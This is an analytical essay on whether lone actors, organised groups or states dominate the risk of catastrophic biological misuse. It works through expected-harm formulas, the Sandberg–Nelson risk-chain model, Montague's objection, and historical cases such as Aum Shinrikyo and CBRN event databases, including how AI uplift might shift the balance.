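# Which Actors Pose the Greatest Risk of Catastrophic Misuse: Many Weak Individuals, Organised Groups or States

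## What it means for one class of actor to dominate the risk

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death or comparable harm. Few actors are both able and willing to do this. Governments with weapons laboratories could kill on an enormous scale, but they usually hold back because they have territory and populations to lose. The few private people who want mass death mostly lack the training, money or patience to cause it. Most of the literature on the subject concerns biological weapons.

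As Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. A person with the skill to start an epidemic has probably spent years on a doctorate and has a career to lose, and hardly anyone in that position wants to kill strangers for no gain. Amodei's exceptions include Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher suspected of the deadly letter attacks of 2001. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly observes that terrorists rarely have deep expertise or the resources to use it. Amodei fears that AI will break the correlation by giving an expert's skill to people who already have the motive.

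AI developers need to know which actors pose the greatest risk because a test for dangerous capabilities means little until they say whose capabilities the model might extend. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that four of the twelve developers with published safety policies did not say whom their models might help. Governments need to know because police work might catch a lone attacker, and treaties and threats of retaliation might restrain a hostile state, but neither approach does much against the other kind of actor.

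### The classes

An actor class is a set of possible perpetrators grouped by resources and organisation. A lone actor is an individual, or a cell of up to about five people, acting without direction from any organisation or state. An organised group is a terrorist organisation, cult or similar body with members, money and a command structure but no state backing. A state programme is a weapons effort that a government runs or protects.

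The limit of five people comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI. Righetti divides possible biological attackers into five tiers, which fit the three classes roughly as follows.

| Tier | People | Facilities | Budget | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic, at home | $10,000–$1 million | Lone actor |
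| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5, with relevant doctorates | Perhaps a university's | $10,000–$1 million | Lone actor |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million–$100 million | Organised group |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs | Purpose-built | $10 million–$1 billion | Organised group or state |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team | State of the art | $100 million–$10 billion | Probably a state |

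The budgets overlap because real actors lie on a continuum. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds, according to estimates collected by Righetti. South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological programme, Iraq about $80 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. On money alone, the two smaller state programmes are much closer to the cult than to the Soviet programme.

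An actor's affiliation can also be unclear. Righetti counts Ivins as a lone actor, although a government paid for his training and his laboratory, and also counts Omar Mateen, who killed in the name of a jihadist movement that never gave him an order. Studies of cyberattacks deal with this by grading the operation instead of the perpetrator. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) borrows a five-step scale that runs from a hobbyist's attempt to the top-priority operation of a leading cyber power, and labels each actor by the highest step it could manage. A class label is best read the same way, as the most that its members could manage, because states can run cheap and clumsy operations too.

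### The basic formula

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over possible events. For a whole class, a rough version is a product of four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × yearly rate of intent × chance of success × harm if successful

The rate of intent here means the share of actors who form the aim and act on it in a given year. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses nearly the same expression for catastrophic terrorism (attempt rate × success rate × severity), but combines the first two factors used here into the attempt rate. Righetti instead breaks the chance of success into several parts. Neither choice changes the arithmetic, though a finer breakdown makes it easier to find which number two people disagree about.

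Here is an example. Every figure in it is invented.

| | Lone actors | Organised groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 100 million | 100 | 20 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 |
| Deaths if successful | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |

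Lone actors outnumber the other classes by a factor of a million and make ten attempts a year, compared with one a year by groups and one every five hundred years by states. Yet they rank last in expected deaths because almost all their attempts fail. States rank first, but their lead depends on a rate of intent that nobody can observe directly. If that rate were ten times lower, the expected deaths from states would fall to 100, level with lone actors and below groups.

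The formula multiplies averages, which gives the right answer only if intent and skill are unrelated within the class, so the puzzle of ability and motive arises here too. Suppose the class makes one attempt a year, and one person in a hundred has a 10% chance of success while everyone else has none. The average chance is one in a thousand, so the formula predicts one success in a thousand years. But if the skilled people make all the attempts, successes come once a decade, and if the unskilled people make them all, successes never come. The averages are the same in all three cases. This is why Righetti works out separate figures for biology PhDs, science graduates and everyone else, and why Amodei's worry is serious. A tool that gave unskilled people the skills of experts would remove a protection that the averages don't reflect.

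### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success due to AI, compared with the tools available without it. Researchers usually measure it with a controlled trial, in which some participants get the model, others do not, and the difference in their results is the uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition along these lines. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary internet search. The same novices would not necessarily be four times as likely to carry out an attack, since answering questions is only one part of what an attack requires.

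Marginal risk is the part of the risk that exists only because a given AI system is available. If AI changes only the chance of success, marginal risk is the uplift multiplied by the other three factors. Suppose in the invented example that AI makes success five times as likely for lone actors, 60% more likely for groups and 10% more likely for states. Expected deaths per year then rise from 100 to 500 for lone actors, from 250 to 400 for groups and from 1,000 to 1,100 for states.

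Uneven gains of this kind are plausible for a simple reason. An actor who already succeeds half the time can at most double that chance, whereas one who succeeds once in ten thousand attempts has a great deal of room. Righetti chose to study non-experts partly on this ground, citing an earlier assessment that put a novice's present chance of success at 0–5% and a highly skilled individual's at 55–75%. (Those are judgements about a technical task, and a completed attack would need more.)

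AI could also change the other factors. Kempkey and colleagues expect help with planning to raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. In Righetti's model, too, less-trained people may try more often once they have a capable assistant. A trial that measures only skill would miss any increase in attempts, because the researchers ask its volunteers to try.

Any figure for marginal risk also depends on what the new system is compared with. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparison with existing tools and proprietary models, since a release that only copies what is already cheap and accessible adds little risk. This is reasonable for judging one release, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a moving baseline can hide a rise in the absolute level of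 risk. If five successive models each raise the existing risk by 10%, each increase looks modest, but the total risk rises by 61%. Estimates of how much of the danger from lone actors is due to AI will therefore depend heavily on whether the baseline is last month's models or a world without such models.

### Four claims in one word

"Dominates" can express at least four different claims about a class:

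- it accounts for the largest share of total expected harm;
- it is the likeliest source of the next catastrophe;
- it accounts for the largest share of the increase due to AI;
- it accounts for the largest share of the harm that safeguards can remove.

The invented example, with AI included, can show how much these claims differ. The last one needs another assumption, so suppose the available safeguards could remove 40% of the expected harm from lone actors, 75% from groups (which have members to recruit as informers and bank accounts to watch) and 5% from states.

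| Share of | Lone actors | Organised groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | 25% | 20% | 55% |
| Successful attacks | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Increase due to AI | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| Harm that safeguards can remove | 36% | 54% | 10% |

States contribute the most to the total risk. Groups are the most likely source of the next catastrophe because they succeed most often, though each success kills fewer people. Lone actors contribute the most to the increase in risk due to AI. Groups narrowly account for the largest share of the harm that safeguards could prevent, but lone actors would overtake them if safeguards could stop 70% of the harm from lone actors instead of 40%. This last ranking depends as much on the tools of governments and companies as on the actors themselves, so a new tool can change it even if the threat stays the same.

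Some disagreements look smaller once claims about the total risk are separated from claims about how much AI increases it. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, who complain that AI companies concentrate too heavily on the lone terrorist with a virus and leave states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Righetti's report focuses on that lone terrorist, partly because lone actors are among the least able today and so leave AI the most room to make a difference. That is a claim about the increase, while Hersman and Nelson are worried about the rest of the total, so they and Righetti could both be right. A company would be misreading Righetti's report if it took it as a ranking of all sources of biological risk, since Righetti also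 calls for separate work on states and better-resourced groups.

A class of actor can also dominate the risk by being the *likeliest source* of an attack. In the mathematical model in *Who Should We Fear More*, the actor probably responsible for a biological event, if one occurred, is usually a powerful one, even though weak actors are far more numerous. That result can reverse quickly as the number of steps needed for an attack falls. This ranking by frequency would carry over to expected harm only if every class did about the same damage when it succeeded, and there is little reason to think so.

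### Two choices of scope

The first complication is accidents, which the definition of catastrophic misuse as deliberate use leaves out. Weapons programmes can leak, and Righetti lists accidental release alongside deliberate misuse as a route to harm, giving the 1979 leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk as an example. One reason to exclude accidents is that nobody intended the deaths and the remedy is better containment. They could still be included because the government did intend to build the weapon, and without the programme there would have been nothing to leak. The choice matters most for states, because fear of retaliation or of blowback (harm that a weapon does to the side that used it) may keep a government from attacking but cannot stop a leak once the weapon exists. If the invented example also included one accidental release every thousand years across all twenty states combined,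 as deadly as a deliberate attack, the states' share of expected harm would rise from 55% to 70%.

The other choice is how many deaths make a catastrophe. Righetti sets the threshold for an epidemic at more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, while a definition from the AI developer OpenAI, which Righetti quotes, is death or grave injury to "thousands". In the example, all three classes can cause a catastrophe if the threshold is 10,000 deaths. At 75,000, organised groups no longer can, and lone actors become the most likely source of the next one. At 500,000, only states can. Real attacks by any one class would vary widely in size, so the change would be more gradual, but a higher threshold would still increase the share of the risk from whichever class is most likely to do something extreme. There is also less evidence at higher thresholds. An organised group killed nearly 3,000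 people in the attacks of September 11, 2001, which is enough to pass a threshold set in the thousands. No terrorist attack has killed 10,000, so above that number every estimate for lone actors and organised groups is extrapolated from smaller events.

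## How numbers trade off against capability

Weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones, but each weak actor is far less likely to succeed. The more steeply the chance of success rises with resources, the more likely it is that an attack would come from a strong actor. In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published a small mathematical model of this trade-off in *Health Security*. *Who Should We Fear More* compares biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments. Later writers on both sides of the argument have used its framework.

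### The risk chain

A risk chain is the sequence of steps that must all succeed for an actor who intends harm to cause it. Sandberg and Nelson make one assumption each about the actors, the steps and how the steps combine.

The model represents each actor by a single number, power, which combines money, skill, staff, equipment and anything else that helps. Power follows a power law, which means that each time power rises by a fixed factor, the number of actors who have that much falls by a fixed factor. Wealth and company size are distributed this way, with a few very large values and many small ones. Human height is not, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Andriani and McKelvey (2009), in *From Gaussian to Paretian Thinking*, argue that such distributions are pervasive in organisations. That makes the assumption reasonable for actors with budgets and staff, although they were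 not writing about the capacity for mass killing, which is much harder to measure than turnover.

The chance of passing a step is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of power. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, so doubling a hobbyist's budget barely raises the chance. It climbs steeply in the middle, then flattens again just below certainty, where adding a second world-class laboratory to the first helps little.

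Finally, an actor must pass all N steps, and the steps are independent, so the chance of completing the chain is the chance of passing one step multiplied by itself N times. In symbols, with x for power and s(x) for the chance of passing one step:

number of actors with power x ∝ x^(−α)

chance of completing the chain = s(x)^N

expected successes by actors with power x ∝ x^(−α) × s(x)^N

The exponent α sets how quickly the number of actors falls as power rises. One of the simplest suitable S-curves is s(x) = x / (x + θ), where θ is the power at which an actor passes a step half the time. (The curve is S-shaped when power is plotted on a logarithmic scale.) The table below uses this curve with invented numbers. In it, the number of actors falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in power, and every actor makes one attempt.

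| Power, as a multiple of θ | Actors | Chance per step | Successes with 1 step | With 3 steps | With 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1% | 990 | 0.1 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 9% | 909 | 7.5 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 125 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 91% | 91 | 75 | 56 |
| 100 | 10 | 99% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With one step, the weakest actors cause the most events, but with six, most events come from the hundred actors at ten times θ, who make up less than a thousandth of the total. *Who Should We Fear More* also found that the likely perpetrator is highly powered, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

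"Highly powered" need not mean the most powerful. The ten strongest actors in the table never account for the largest share of successes, because beyond a certain point extra power adds almost nothing to the chance of success, while the number of actors who have it keeps falling. The result also depends on α. If the number of actors fell a hundredfold with each tenfold rise in power, the two most powerful groups in the table would account for 27% of successes in the six-step chain instead of 81%.

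Researchers studying other kinds of misuse use much the same structure. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* covers nine scenarios for AI-assisted cyberattacks and breaks the chance of success down by attack step.

### A million weak actors and ten strong ones

Suppose a million weak actors and ten strong ones each attempt an attack once, so intent is equal. The attack has N steps, and the probability of passing each step is 0.1 for a weak actor and 0.9 for a strong one. The expected number of successes is then 1,000,000 × 0.1^N for the weak actors and 10 × 0.9^N for the strong ones.

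| Steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Strong actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 7.3 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 6.6 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 | 37% |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 98% |

The lead changes hands between five steps and six. Weak actors outnumber strong ones by 100,000 to one, and a strong actor is nine times as likely to pass each step, so the two classes draw level when 9^N = 100,000, which gives N ≈ 5.2. More generally:

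crossover = log(weak actors ÷ strong actors) ÷ log(strong chance per step ÷ weak chance per step)

The number of actors matters less here than one might expect. Ten times as many weak actors would move the crossover by only about one step, because the calculation includes the number of actors once and their capability N times. Warnings that biotechnology has put dangerous tools within reach of many more people are therefore incomplete without an account of how far those people would get.

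Small changes in capability, by contrast, matter a lot. If weak actors passed each step with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1, their expected successes over six steps would rise from 1 to 11 and exceed those of strong actors. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on multiplicative processes like this one, makes the general point that small differences at each step can produce large differences in the final outcome.

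The same compounding magnifies errors in the data. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, applied a five-step chain to a trial by OpenAI in which 50 people had a chatbot and the internet and 50 had the internet alone. Walsh used experts' scores of the participants' written answers as stand-ins for the chance of passing each step. With the harm fixed at 100,000 deaths, expected deaths came to 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. Raising the typical chance per step from about 35% to about 44% is enough to produce this more than threefold increase. OpenAI's researchers had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so the increase may be noise. Walsh offers the calculation as an illustration of method, and it should not carry more weight than that.

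### Steps of unequal difficulty

In practice, some steps are harder than others, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step is then the main limit on what an actor can do. An actor who already succeeds at the easy steps nine times in ten gains almost nothing by getting better at them.

In the three-step version of the example, weak actors have 1,000 expected successes and strong actors have 7. If one of the three steps is instead so hard that weak actors pass it once in a million tries and strong actors half the time, weak actors' expected successes fall to 0.01 and strong actors' to about 4. Making one step this hard does more to reverse the ranking than adding three ordinary steps would.

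The hard step could do so only because resources help with it. Suppose instead that passing it is pure luck, and everyone succeeds once in a thousand tries. Then weak actors can expect 10 successes and strong actors 0.008, so the weak lead by more than before. Strong actors can expect more successes when the product of their advantages at each step exceeds the ratio of weak actors to strong ones. A step that is equally hard for everyone lowers the total risk but doesn't change that product.

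### How well the assumptions hold

Independence is the easiest assumption to fault. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, which reviewed the US government's 2006 assessment of biological threats, concluded that trees of event probabilities are not enough on their own to model terrorism. One reason is that terrorists look at the obstacles and choose a route around them, which a chain of independent probabilities leaves out. Walsh adds that a plot may skip some steps of the standard chain, and that probability and harm are linked. For instance, a more dangerous agent may be harder to obtain, and a more severe outbreak may provoke a stronger public health response.

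An actor's skill also affects the outcome at every step. Suppose 1% of the million weak actors pass each step half the time, while the rest do slightly worse than before, so the average chance of passing a step stays at 0.1. The expected number of successes over six steps is then 157 instead of 1, and nearly all come from the talented 1%. Sandberg and Nelson's full model partly accounts for this, because it gives each actor a level of power that applies at every step. The two-class version does not, and neither does any estimate that assigns an average chance to "lone actors" as a block.

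Persistence has a similar effect. If every actor could make three tries at each step, weak actors would achieve 396 successes over six steps and strong ones 10. This probably overstates weak actors' success, because someone who fails through lack of understanding will often fail again in the same way, and a failed attempt can end in injury or arrest. But allowing only one try per step underestimates anyone patient enough to keep trying.

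The assumption that power can be measured on a single scale is harder to fix. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that jihadists have murdered tens of thousands of people, but none with a biological agent. The most lethal bioterrorist attack of recent decades was the 2001 letters, which killed five people and which the FBI attributed to Ivins, the biodefence researcher. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State were far more powerful than Ivins in membership and money, but far less powerful in training and access.

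Two such actors who rank equally on a single scale can have very different chances of completing a chain of steps. Suppose an expert passes each technical step with probability 0.9 and each logistical step with probability 0.1, and a group has the opposite strengths. If five of the six steps are technical, the expert is about 6,600 times as likely as the group to complete all six. If five are logistical, the group has that advantage instead. People who disagree about whether groups are more dangerous than individuals often disagree about which kind of step is the bottleneck.

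The ranking depends most on the assumption that all these actors have equal intent, which is almost certainly false. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report no evidence that any state programme directly tried to develop or deploy a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's existence, although they think deterrence or a war between great powers could give states an incentive to do so. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced actors. It argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could, and that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble mostly because they could not get the technology.

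A difference in intent has the same effect as a difference in numbers. If a strong actor is only a hundredth as likely as a weak one to make an attempt, the ten strong actors together can be expected to make a tenth as many attempts as one weak actor. This moves the crossover by only about two steps, from just over five to just over seven, though that is enough to put weak actors ahead by about 19 to one at six steps. Intent would outweigh capability in a long chain only if strong actors were many orders of magnitude more reluctant than weak ones. Some states may be, but intent is too rare and too poorly observed to settle the question by calculation.

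### Montague's objection

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Michael Montague, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that finding out whether a new agent will spread in the real world is so much harder than the other steps in developing a biological weapon that it rules out weak actors altogether.

The argument applies to weapons that could cause a global catastrophe. Montague reasons that such an agent must spread by itself far beyond where it is released. Otherwise, like a chemical weapon, it is only as powerful as the system that delivers it. It must also be novel, because defenders can respond quickly to an agent they already understand. But the attacker doesn't understand a novel agent either. Montague estimates that at least 99% of its spread depends on the surroundings rather than the agent itself, so nobody can calculate the spread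 from the design. The developer has to test the agent because, as Montague argues, no amount of intelligence can replace the missing information, just as none can solve Y = X + 7 without knowing more.

Testing of this kind is slow and expensive, and a developer has to repeat it because all technologies develop through rounds of designing, building, testing and learning. Each round waits for the results of the last. In Montague's view, releasing prototypes to see what happens does not avoid this expense. If the effects are clear enough for the developer to follow, the authorities can see them too, and if they are not, the developer has to spend resources measuring them.

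Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the earlier ones. Only a deliberate and well-resourced developer could complete it, which rules out accidental inventors and lone actors. States have the resources but mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves organisations large enough to pay for the work, small enough to escape notice and malevolent enough to want the result. Montague's examples are Aum Shinrikyo and Rajneeshpuram, a religious commune in Oregon, some of whose members carried out a food-poisoning attack in 1984.

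Montague presents all this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson's supposed view that weak actors, as a class, pose most of the danger, but the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More* gives the opposite as its main result. In their model, weak actors overtake strong ones only as the chain gets shorter. Montague is right that a very hard step would matter in that model, but it would strengthen their main result. Montague's argument instead counts against the popular inference from their work that cheaper biotechnology has already shortened the chain enough for weak actors to overtake strong ones.

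### Known agents and luck

The most direct reply is that an attacker could use a pathogen that already spreads, which would remove the hard step of testing whether it does. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) bases its case for stronger defences partly on the existence of natural pathogens worse than the virus behind Covid-19 and on growing access to powerful biotechnology.

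Montague anticipates this, arguing that someone who uses a known agent is a biological threat but no longer a *biotechnological* one, and does less harm the more vaccines, tests and experience defenders already have. The distinction makes sense for a theory of engineered weapons but is less useful for judging who might kill a great many people. Familiarity also protects less than Montague suggests. Covid-19 killed more people in 2021, when vaccines and tests existed, than in 2020.

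Much depends on the threshold for a catastrophe. Montague is concerned with global catastrophes and human extinction. An outbreak could pass Righetti's threshold of 10,000 excess deaths and still fall far short of Montague's. At the lower threshold, the claim that only novel agents matter loses most of its support, and so does the claim that rests on it, that every serious attacker must go through the hard step.

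The other reply is that a reckless attacker could get lucky by releasing an agent without knowing whether it will spread. Montague answers that an untested agent will almost always either fail to spread or not be very novel. Most genetically altered organisms do poorly in the wild, and the exceptions have been close relatives of organisms that were already thriving there.

"Almost always" is not enough to settle the question when the number of attempts could be large. In the three-step example, 10,000 weak actors and about eight strong ones get past the two ordinary steps. Let the strong pass the hard step one time in ten, for 0.8 expected successes. If an untested release works once in ten million tries, weak actors can expect 0.001 successes and Montague's conclusion stands comfortably. If it works once in ten thousand tries, they can expect 1, and they lead. Montague's range for the difficulty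 of the step, read as odds, covers both cases. Montague offers that range as a judgement and does not derive it, so the most important number in the argument is also the least certain. (The million attempts are invented too, and real attempts are far rarer. Fewer attempts by weak actors would favour Montague.)

Montague attributes the difficulty partly to expense, which favours rich actors. But it may also be partly that wild ecosystems are unpredictable beyond a certain point, however much data anyone collects. To the extent that this is true, spending more does not help, and success depends more on chance, which favours the more numerous actors.

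CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, quotes a 2020 warning from scientists at the US Military Academy that engineering biological agents requires less education and skill as the technology improves. Montague accepts that the early steps have become easier but denies that this matters much. Montague is right in the once-in-ten-million case, where even if weak actors became certain to pass both ordinary steps, their expected successes would rise a hundredfold to only 0.1. In the once-in-ten-thousand case, the same change would raise their expected successes from 1 to 100.

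Montague also holds that AI cannot ease the hard step, because the developer lacks real-world data. Walsh points to a possible exception, since AI design tools might reduce the number of rounds of building and testing. In 2024 Walsh found too little published evidence to say by how much, and well-funded developers would also benefit from any reduction. If a developer had to run an expensive test three times instead of thirty, testing would still be expensive, but more organisations could afford it.

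The difficulty of this step is also a problem for Montague's own ranking. Aum Shinrikyo spent heavily but never came close to producing a novel, self-spreading agent. If the hard step really is millions of times harder than the rest, groups of that size should fail at it almost as reliably as individuals do, and states would rank first by a wide margin on capability alone. Montague puts groups ahead of states only by adding that states have little wish to use such weapons, which is a claim about intent and does not follow from the difficulty of testing.

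## How rare the intent to cause mass death is

Montague's ranking and Sandberg and Nelson's both depend on how many people want mass death and would work to bring it about.

Hardly anyone intends to cause mass death, even among murderers. According to figures that Righetti collects, the United States has 50 to 80 homicides per million person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year). Mass shootings are several hundred times rarer, at about 0.08 per million adult person-years, and those in public places, where the victims are more likely to be strangers, are rarer still, at about 0.015. Someone who sets out to start an epidemic must also be willing to spend months on a method that no terrorist has ever made work. The main public database lists only 13 cases worldwide between 1993 and 2024 of individuals pursuing a biological agent other than a toxin (a poison made by a living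 thing, which does not spread from person to person).

Mass-casualty intent means aiming to kill very many people indiscriminately and being willing to work towards it. The second condition excludes many people. Some will say in a survey that a pandemic would be good, but fewer would press a button to start one, and fewer still would take up laboratory work to do so.

### The record of attempts

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024 in the University of Maryland's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Event Database. They range from abandoned plots to completed attacks. About 77% involved chemical agents and 22% biological ones. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 28 were biological, and all the biological ones since 2011 have used toxins. The agents killed at least 546 people in 35 years, less than a fifth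 of the number who died on September 11, 2001. Binder expects the true figure to be higher, because public sources don't give enough information to count the dead in 28 of the attacks.

Formal groups account for 64% of the events, individuals for 14% and small independent cells for 8%, with the rest unknown. The database covers mainly ideological violence, so these figures understate the importance of lone actors. In a smaller companion database of 71 criminal events, individuals were responsible for 87%. A third database describes 541 people who used or sought such weapons. Of the 184 who acted alone, 136 had criminal motives. Twelve individuals each killed five or more people, 203 in all, and all twelve were criminals without an ideological cause. Few of these criminals intended mass casualties, and Binder adds that large casualty counts in criminal cases sometimes came from ignorance or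 indifference.

The main database also shows how often people who wanted such a weapon got one. The table rearranges Righetti's counts from a slightly earlier version of the database.

| | Attempts to acquire | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, biological | 48 | 10 | 21% |
| All other actors, biological | 82 | 16 | 20% |
| Individuals, other weapons | 34 | 11 | 32% |
| All other actors, other weapons | 417 | 226 | 54% |

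The "other actors" are mostly organised groups. They did much better than individuals with chemical and other weapons but no better with biological ones. All the shares are probably too high, because successes are easier to observe than failures. Success is also a modest standard here, since 35 of the 48 individuals in the first row sought toxins, which cannot start an epidemic.

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, catalogued cases from the whole twentieth century, and later revisions extended the catalogue to the end of 2000. Public sources alleged 54 cases of terrorist interest in biological agents, and Carus could substantiate 27. The terrorists acquired an agent in eight of these, used or tried to use it in five, and are known to have harmed people in one, the Rajneeshee food poisoning in Oregon, which made an estimated 751 people ill and killed nobody. Mass murder was the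 aim in at most four of the 27 cases. In the others, the terrorists' aims included killing a particular person, making a political gesture and lowering turnout at a local election.

Carus concludes from this that some people plainly wanted to inflict mass casualties with biological agents but failed because they lacked the capability.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo combined members, money and mass-casualty intent more clearly than any other organised group on record. Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026) that it had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. It also recruited talented people, including scientists. Its beliefs were apocalyptic, and Carus concludes that it wanted to kill large numbers of people as part of an effort to seize control of Japan.

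The cult tried biological weapons before chemical ones. It had members trained in microbiology, took an interest in several agents and tried several times to release them, including one attempt allegedly aimed at an American naval base. Carus found no evidence that it ever produced a pathogen or toxin.

The cult then made a nerve agent. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, describes three releases. In March 1994 the cult tried to assassinate the leader of a rival sect, but the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. In June it killed seven people in Matsumoto. On March 20, 1995, it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500.

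The fullest study of these programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wrote for the Center for New American Security. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that the team interviewed key members of the cult at length, including some on death row. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained the difference by saying that someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a practical feel gained in a laboratory.

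Lack of money doesn't explain the failure. The cult spent roughly $60 million on weapons from a fortune that Righetti puts at between $500 million and $2 billion in today's money, so it could have spent at least eight times as much.

People on both sides of the debate cite Aum's case. Bergen takes it as evidence that even terrorists with scientists and a lot of money could not build a true weapon of mass destruction. Carus takes it as a warning, because American intelligence officials entirely missed the rise of a rich and openly hostile group. Both readings are fair, but the first rests on a sample of one. A group with a one-in-four chance of success would usually fail, so Aum's failure is weak evidence that the next such group would fail too. The case is much better evidence about intent, since it shows that an organisation can pursue a plan for mass murder for years without breaking up.

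### Why al-Qaeda and the Islamic State mostly chose other weapons

Al-Qaeda was certainly interested in weapons of mass destruction. CTC Sentinel describes a meeting before September 11 between Osama bin Laden and a Pakistani nuclear scientist whose government had dismissed him for his militant views. In 2003 a Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling that approved the use of such weapons against American civilians. In 2006 and 2007 al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of crude chemical bombs, but the CIA officer who led operations against the network told Bergen that the blasts, not the chemical, were killing the victims. The Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had some 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, but its chemical weapons were not much better.

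The two groups relied on other weapons partly because of cost. The September 11 plot cost al-Qaeda about $900,000 in today's money, according to Righetti, or roughly $300 for each person killed. Aum spent about $60 million, and its three nerve-agent attacks killed 20 people, or $3 million for each person killed. Aum's total includes all its failed research, but any group that tries an unproven weapon has to pay for its failures too. Lone attackers face a similar choice. As Bergen points out, Omar Mateen killed 49 people with guns, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with his letters.

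Terrorist leaders also dislike technical risk. Al-Qaeda's leadership initially hesitated even over the September 11 plan because of its scale and complexity. Binder reports that plotters are known to have abandoned 32 of the CBRN plots in the Maryland database. At least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons, so those plotters still wanted to kill.

A movement that claims to defend a community has a further reason to avoid contagious weapons, because an epidemic would kill its own people. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State both directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Even Covid-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to them. They often used chemical weapons for military purposes. At least 43% of all attacks in the Maryland database took place during an active insurgency, where a weapon can be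 useful without killing many people.

If technology made biological weapons cheap and reliable, the objections about cost and risk would disappear, leaving only the fear of killing one's own side. That fear is weaker for an apocalyptic cult, and for a lone actor with no community to protect.

### From cases to a yearly rate

Righetti uses this history to estimate the share of people who would, in a given year, put at least a month of serious effort into making a virus to start an epidemic. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so Righetti compares several reference classes (sets of similar events with better data).

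| Evidence | Rate per million person-years | Righetti's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN plots | about 0.01 (STEM graduates) | Rough estimate |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 | Rough estimate |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002–0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 1–100 (biology PhDs); 0.01–100 (STEM graduates) | Upper bound |

The estimate from past plots starts with the 13 cases of individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins. Righetti assumes that half of them had degrees and divides by the roughly 21 million people worldwide who have a science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) degree and enough money for an attempt, over 30 years. That gives one case per 100 million person-years. As a check, the researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed cases since 1970 and judged which perpetrators would have pursued a pandemic agent if the technology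 had been available. She estimated about 2.5 graduates, or one per 450 million person-years. Her list consists of organisations, and Aum Shinrikyo is the only strong case, so this evidence about lone actors comes largely from groups.

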